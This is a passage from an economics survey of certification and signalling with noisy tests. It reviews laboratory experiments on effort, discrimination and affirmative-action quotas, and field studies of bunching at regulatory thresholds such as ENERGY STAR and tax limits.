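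This result is consistent with Xiao's finding that a minimum standard beats full disclosure, because the models differ. Xiao's producers can reach the minimum for certain, and strong ones do more to separate themselves from weak ones. The agents in Saeedi and Shourideh's basic model have no private ability to reveal and cannot control exactly where their results fall. Saeedi and Shourideh's result also does not apply directly to a licensing board, which must license each nurse or refuse and cannot leave the market to set pay according to the score.

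Even with noise, full disclosure is no longer best if effort changes the spread of results. Research effort, for example, may produce more breakthroughs and more failures. Saeedi and Shourideh show that the intermediary should then lump poor results together, so that the agent is not punished for failures that effort makes more likely. Careful maintenance makes results more uniform, in which case the intermediary should lump the best results together and report the poor ones in detail.

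They also allow for window dressing, where agents improve the indicator without improving quality. A student might then both study and cram, and the best rating depends on whether high scores are better evidence of studying or of cramming. If the relative strength of that evidence changes steadily along the scale, the best rating hides detail at only one end. This can happen even when full disclosure would be best for each kind of effort alone.

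*Moral Hazard, Certification, and Information Design*, by Weksler and Zik, presents a model in which hidden effort makes an agent competent only with some probability, and an imperfect test then gives noisy evidence of competence. The agent knows how costly effort is, but the market does not. Before the agent chooses whether to make the effort, the principal can publish information about its cost, which affects how much competence the market expects and therefore what a test result is worth. Whatever the test, the best policy is to disclose the exact cost up to a cutoff and group all higher costs together. A principal who does not know the agent's cost can do just as well by offering the test at a menu of prices.

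## Evidence from experiments and from real thresholds

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe an applicant's type directly, and records of effort are rare. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the types, pays people according to the model and sees how much effort they choose each time.

### Signalling with and without noise

Jeitschko and Normann tested their two-type model on 160 people at the University of Bonn. In each of eight sessions, 20 people played 40 rounds, with a new partner every round. One person in each pair played a worker and the other a personnel manager, and participants switched roles every five rounds. The computer told the worker, but not the manager, whether the worker was suitable for the job. The worker then chose an effort between 25 and 65 from a table of payoffs, without doing a task. Employment was worth 100 points to the worker, and a correct decision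 was worth 100 points to the manager.

In half the sessions the manager saw the worker's exact effort. In the other half the computer added normal noise with a standard deviation of 5, which the instructions explained with a chart of 100 past errors instead of a formula. The share of suitable workers was either one-third or two-thirds. Each of the four combinations of noise condition and share had four groups of ten people, who interacted only within their group. After every round, both partners learned the worker's type and true effort. The results below come from the last 20 rounds, when behaviour had mostly settled.

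| Share of suitable workers | Noise | Unsuitable workers' effort: predicted | Observed | Suitable workers' effort: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | None | 40.0 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 51.6 |
| One-third | 5 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Two-thirds | None | 50.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |

Average effort is often several points off the predicted level, but the four treatments rank in the predicted order for both unsuitable and suitable workers.

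The theory's most distinctive prediction is that noise separates the two types when two-thirds of workers are suitable. Both types should choose 50 without noise, but their efforts should differ by 6 points with noise. The observed gaps were 4.0 points without noise and 5.8 with it. Pooling was therefore incomplete, although 60% of all choices in the treatment without noise were exactly 50. The gap was larger with noise, as predicted, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). When only a third of workers were suitable, the types separated with and without noise, as predicted, but by about 7 points instead of the predicted 12 to 14.

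Jeitschko and Normann count a worker as signalling if he or she chooses more effort than he or she would prefer if employment were not at stake. That preferred effort is 40 for unsuitable workers and 50 for suitable ones. In theory, everyone signals when there is noise, but only the rarer type, a third of workers in either treatment, signals when there is none. Subjects signalled in 62.8% of choices with noise and 47.8% without. Noise therefore increased signalling, as expected, but by much less than the theory implies.

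Subjects seemed to understand how noise changed the incentive to exert effort. When the manager sees effort exactly, an unsuitable worker gains little from an effort between 40 and 50, because in theory it reveals that the worker is unsuitable. With noise, the same effort might produce a score that convinces the manager the worker is suitable. Unsuitable workers chose efforts in that range 39% of the time with noise and less than 6% of the time without it.

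The theory predicts that the rarer type of worker will exceed its preferred effort by more, but unsuitable workers had the larger excess in every group, even when they were the majority. With noise and one-third of workers suitable, unsuitable workers went 5.2 points above their preferred effort and suitable workers 2.8, whereas the theory predicts 2.5 and 5.0. Jeitschko and Normann find some support for a weaker version of the prediction, since suitable workers' excess was about half that of unsuitable workers when suitable workers were rare and about a quarter when they were common. They suggest that unsuitable workers may have enjoyed winning the job for its own sake, as contestants in other experiments seem to.

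Subjects also had only a weak incentive to move closer to equilibrium, because their mistakes reduced their payoffs only slightly. Jeitschko and Normann calculated the effort that would have given each type the highest payoff, given how managers actually decided. The average choice was within 3.5 points of that effort in all eight cases, and the largest expected loss was 5.6% of the worker's payoff.

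The same calculation gives a reason why pooling was incomplete. With two-thirds of workers suitable and no noise, the best efforts for the two types of worker were 48.0 and 53.2, rather than 50 for both. Managers did not all apply the same cutoff, which acted as noise because even a worker whose effort was fully visible could not be sure of the decision. Jeitschko and Normann think this is why their model with noise fits better, coming closer to the data in 12 of 14 comparisons. They add that the model predicts wrongful approvals and rejections partly for the wrong reason, because some of those in the experiment were managers' mistakes.

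### Whether noise helped the managers

Employment rates from Jeitschko and Normann's experiment allow a rough check of whether a certifier can gain from a less precise score, although the experiment was not designed to test this. The next table gives the share of correct decisions, assuming the two types of worker appeared in the intended proportions.

| Share of suitable workers | Noise | Correct decisions: predicted | Observed |
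|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | None | 100% | 72% |
| One-third | 5 | 90% | 69% |
| Two-thirds | None | 67% | 75% |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 76% | 70% |

In the lower half of the table, adding noise reduced correct decisions from 75% to 70%, although it was predicted to increase them by breaking up the pooling equilibrium, in which the manager employs everyone and is right only about the suitable two-thirds. Managers without noise did better than predicted because many unsuitable workers failed to imitate the suitable ones, which made the exact score informative. Adding noise widened the gap between the two types' efforts by less than 2 points, but it blurred every score by about 5.

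This is weak evidence against a benefit from noise. Each treatment had only four independent groups, and Jeitschko and Normann found no significant difference in employment rates between treatments with and without noise. The mechanism also differs from Si and Zhou's, in which precision does harm by drawing in bad types who would otherwise give up. The experiment used a favourable prior and compared some noise with none.

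In every treatment, a manager who ignored the score and employed either everyone or no one, whichever was better, would have been right 67% of the time. Using the score improved decisions by 2 to 9 percentage points. The gain was small because the types' efforts overlapped much more than in equilibrium. Managers' cutoffs were close to the ones that would have worked best, though always a little too lenient.

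### Separation where theory rules it out

De Haan and colleagues also tested their model of noisy signalling in an experiment, varying the amount of noise instead of the share of good types. They report that high types who aimed to separate themselves from low types spent more as noise increased, as the theory predicts.

The second result is that, where separation and pooling were both equilibria, subjects tended to separate when noise was lower and to pool when it was higher. In an earlier version of the study, de Haan and colleagues describe noise as a device that selects between equilibria in practice.

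This matters to a certifier considering a less precise exam to discourage bad types. Si and Zhou's calculations assume that applicants and the certifier coordinate on the semi-separating equilibrium. If more noise makes the two sides more likely to pool instead, the certifier could lose the whole value of the exam.

When noise is low and the prior is unfavourable, no separating equilibrium exists, because the certifier would lower its standard too far. The most surprising result was that subjects still separated in this case, and their behaviour was stable.

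De Haan and colleagues explain it with a model of learning in which subjects predict what others will do from those people's past choices, repeat their own choices that paid well, and copy other people's choices. These subjects need not work out the best reply to every possible score, and they can settle into a pattern that a perfectly rational player would deviate from.

The two-type version of the running example suggests why certifiers may not discover the better reply. Half of applicants are type 13, worth 2 to the certifier, and half are type 8, worth −3. With ρ = 1 and a standard of 7, type 13 makes an effort of 8.8 and type 8 gives up. Given these efforts, the certifier would do better with a cutoff of about 4.5, but it can learn this only from good applicants who score below 7. Only 3.5% of type 13s do, so a certifier who sees one applicant per round will wait an average of 57 rounds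 for the first. With ρ = 2, the average wait is about 130 rounds.

A certifier that learns this slowly would keep a high standard without having promised to. Low types would stay away, and greater precision might not do the harm that Si and Zhou predict. The argument is weaker for a licensing board that marks thousands of exam papers at once, because it would see dozens of near misses in its first year and receive complaints from some of those candidates.

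### Self-fulfilling beliefs in the laboratory

In Coate and Loury's model of the labour market, workers become qualified by investing, and employers' low opinion of one group can lead that group to behave in a way that confirms it. Fryer, Goeree and Holt tested for this in a 2005 experiment and found no systematic discrimination. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, repeated the test and added a treatment in which workers from the two groups competed for the same job.

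An experiment in Amsterdam had 144 participants in 12 groups, each with four employers, four "green" workers and four "purple" workers. The colours were arbitrary, and people kept their roles for all 50 rounds. In each round, a worker learned the cost of investing, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, and decided whether to invest. The employer then saw a high or low test result. Investing raised the chance of a high result from 25% to 75%. A job was worth 150 points to the worker, and the employer gained from hiring a worker who had invested and lost from hiring one who had not.

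If employers hire only after a high result, investing is worth half of 150 points, so workers should invest whenever it costs 75 points or less. Three-quarters of them then invest. A worker with a high result has a 90% chance of being qualified, and a worker with a low result has a 50% chance, which is below the 60% that the employer needs. In the other equilibrium, employers hire nobody from a group and nobody in it invests.

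Without competition, discrimination did not arise. Workers of both colours invested about 73% of the time, close to the predicted 75%, and employers hired nearly everyone with a high result. De Haan and colleagues labelled whichever colour employers hired more often as the advantaged one, so some gap was almost inevitable, but it was only 3.1 percentage points. Behaviour did not visibly move toward the equilibrium in which nobody invests. One reason may be that these employers began with no bad experience of either group, whereas Coate and Loury were interested in beliefs that already exist.

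In the other treatment, one green and one purple worker applied for each job, and the gap was larger, at 25.8 points overall and 31.6 points in the second half of the experiment. Employers who saw two high results favoured the advantaged colour by 40.6 points overall and 50.0 points in the second half. Green was the advantaged colour in six of the 12 groups and purple in the other six, so the colours themselves did not cause the gap.

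Competition magnifies small differences in investment between the colours. An employer with one applicant only has to decide whether that applicant is good enough, and applicants of a colour that invests slightly less usually still are. An employer choosing between two applicants with high results has a reason to pick the one whose colour invests more, however small the difference, and this lowers the other colour's reward for investing. In four of the six competing groups, the colour that initially invested less was at a disadvantage by about round 10 and remained so until the end.

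Under the standard theory, the disadvantaged workers should then stop investing altogether. In the experiment they invested less than the advantaged workers, but still at a fairly high rate, because many employers refused to discriminate even when it would have been profitable. De Haan and colleagues classified 10 of the 24 employers as colour-blind. When they added this share of colour-blind employers to the model, it had an equilibrium in which disadvantaged workers invest at costs up to 40 and advantaged workers at costs up to 68. The other employers in this equilibrium discriminate only when both applicants have high results, as they did in the experiment. The published version, *Discrimination in the labour market* (2017), keeps the contrast between the two treatments.

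The finding complicates the case for using quotas and contests to hold a certifier to a high standard, because they also make the certifier compare applicants with each other, and that comparison allowed discrimination here.

### What happens when a quota is introduced and removed

Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, tested Coate and Loury's predictions about affirmative action. Their 90 subjects, at Deakin University in Melbourne, all played workers from a disadvantaged group. A computer played the employers, so the researchers could impose a low opinion of the group instead of waiting for one to develop. The instructions described an "investment game" and did not mention discrimination or quotas.

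Workers who invested either passed the test or got an uncertain result, while those who did not invest either failed or got an uncertain result. Before the quota, employers gave the better job only to workers who passed. Under the quota, they had to promote both groups at the same rate, so they also promoted everyone with an uncertain result and some who had failed.

The subjects played ten rounds without the quota, 15 with it and ten after its removal, plus two practice rounds. Each investment decision counted for ten separate tests, to give subjects more feedback. Feltovich and colleagues compared three cases, with 30 subjects in each. In the "benign" case, the quota should permanently raise investment to the other group's level. In the "patronising" case, it should raise investment a little, and only while it lasts. In the "worsening" case, it should reduce investment, because employers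 would at first promote two-thirds of the workers who failed, leaving workers little reason to invest.

| Case | Before the quota: predicted | Observed | During: predicted | Observed | After: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% | 45% | 40% | 51% | 40% | 48% |
| Patronising | 10% | 41% | 20% | 36% | 10% | 31% |
| Worsening | 40% | 59% | 20% | 46% | 40% | 48% |

In every cell of the table, people invested more than predicted, by 8 to 35 percentage points. The excess tended to shrink with experience but seldom disappeared.

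Feltovich and colleagues conclude that the predicted directions of change largely hold. When the quota was introduced, average investment changed as predicted in the benign and worsening cases. In the patronising case, it fell from 41% to 36%, although the theory predicted a rise. But investment had already been declining and was 31% in the last three rounds before the quota, so the quota did coincide with a rise. The evidence is weaker for removing the quota. Investment appeared to rise in all three cases, although the theory predicts this only in the worsening case.

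Subjects were more likely to invest when the cost was low, as they should be, but investment fell gradually as the cost rose instead of stopping at a particular cost. The certification model makes a similar idealisation by assuming a sharp switch at the threshold type. Many subjects tried when, in theory, they should have given up, and the unsuitable workers in Bonn had the same tendency. If real applicants share it, a certifier that relies on bad types being discouraged will approve more of them than it expects.

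Rare field evidence on removing affirmative action comes from California, where voters banned its use by the state in 1996. Feltovich and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Myers, which found that minority employment there then fell sharply relative to the rest of the United States. In Coate and Loury's terms, the drop suggests that the policy had not changed employers' beliefs. But employers who simply disliked minority workers would have reacted the same way, so employment figures alone cannot separate the two explanations.

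### Thresholds outside the laboratory

De Haan and colleagues argue that field data do not show why a disadvantaged group invests less. Studies of real thresholds usually test only whether the threshold changed behaviour. They look for bunching, an unusually large number of people or firms just on the favourable side of the threshold, and take it as evidence of such a change.

Noise makes bunching harder to see. In the running example with ρ = 1, applicants who try aim between 1.5 and 1.9 points above the standard, and luck spreads their scores into a broad hump above the pass mark. A spike right at a threshold means that people control their results closely, so the clearest cases of bunching come from settings with little noise.

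Manufacturers can design appliances to meet the ENERGY STAR limit on electricity use. In *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), Houde found that refrigerators sold in the United States cluster at the requirement, and that manufacturers charge more for certified models. Models of quality certification without noise predict this for producers who have no reason to do better than the requirement. The effort is useful here because a refrigerator that only just qualifies still saves electricity.

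Firms may also try to stay below a threshold. Onji, in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009), studied Japan's value-added tax, which began in 1989 with a simplified and often favourable scheme for businesses with annual sales of up to 500 million yen. Onji compared the sizes of corporations before and after the tax began and found that they clustered just below the limit afterwards. This comparison makes an older cause for the cluster unlikely. A large firm could qualify by splitting into several smaller companies, which changed its measured size without changing the business much.

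In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch below this figure, although tax rates do not change there. Firms bunched more in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Monitoring works better when there are records to check, so these firms gain more by avoiding it. This is some evidence that how people respond to a threshold depends on how well the authority can measure them. It does not show that better measurement harms the authority, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue for extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms.

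*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines thresholds applied to noisy test scores in Chicago schools. Reforms in 1996 and 2002 judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a set standard. The study compared pupils tested under each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and mathematics results improved for pupils in the middle of the distribution, but there was little sign of a gain for the weakest fifth.

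That fits the logic of a pass mark, where extra effort matters most for someone whose result is uncertain. But the decision to give up was partly the school's, since teachers chose where to direct their attention and the weakest pupils may have been willing to work. The study is therefore better evidence of how schools respond to a standard than of how individual candidates choose their own effort.

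None of these threshold studies varies the precision of the measurement. Adda and Ottaviani's work on European research grants comes closer, because it compares fields with more and less noisy evaluation, but its outcomes are the number of applications and how the budget was divided. To find out whether precision can harm a certifier, a researcher would need an exam that became more accurate while the certifier remained free to choose the pass mark. The researcher would also need to know how well the people who passed later performed, since a rising pass rate could mean either that fewer good candidates failed by bad luck or that more bad ones had started to prepare.
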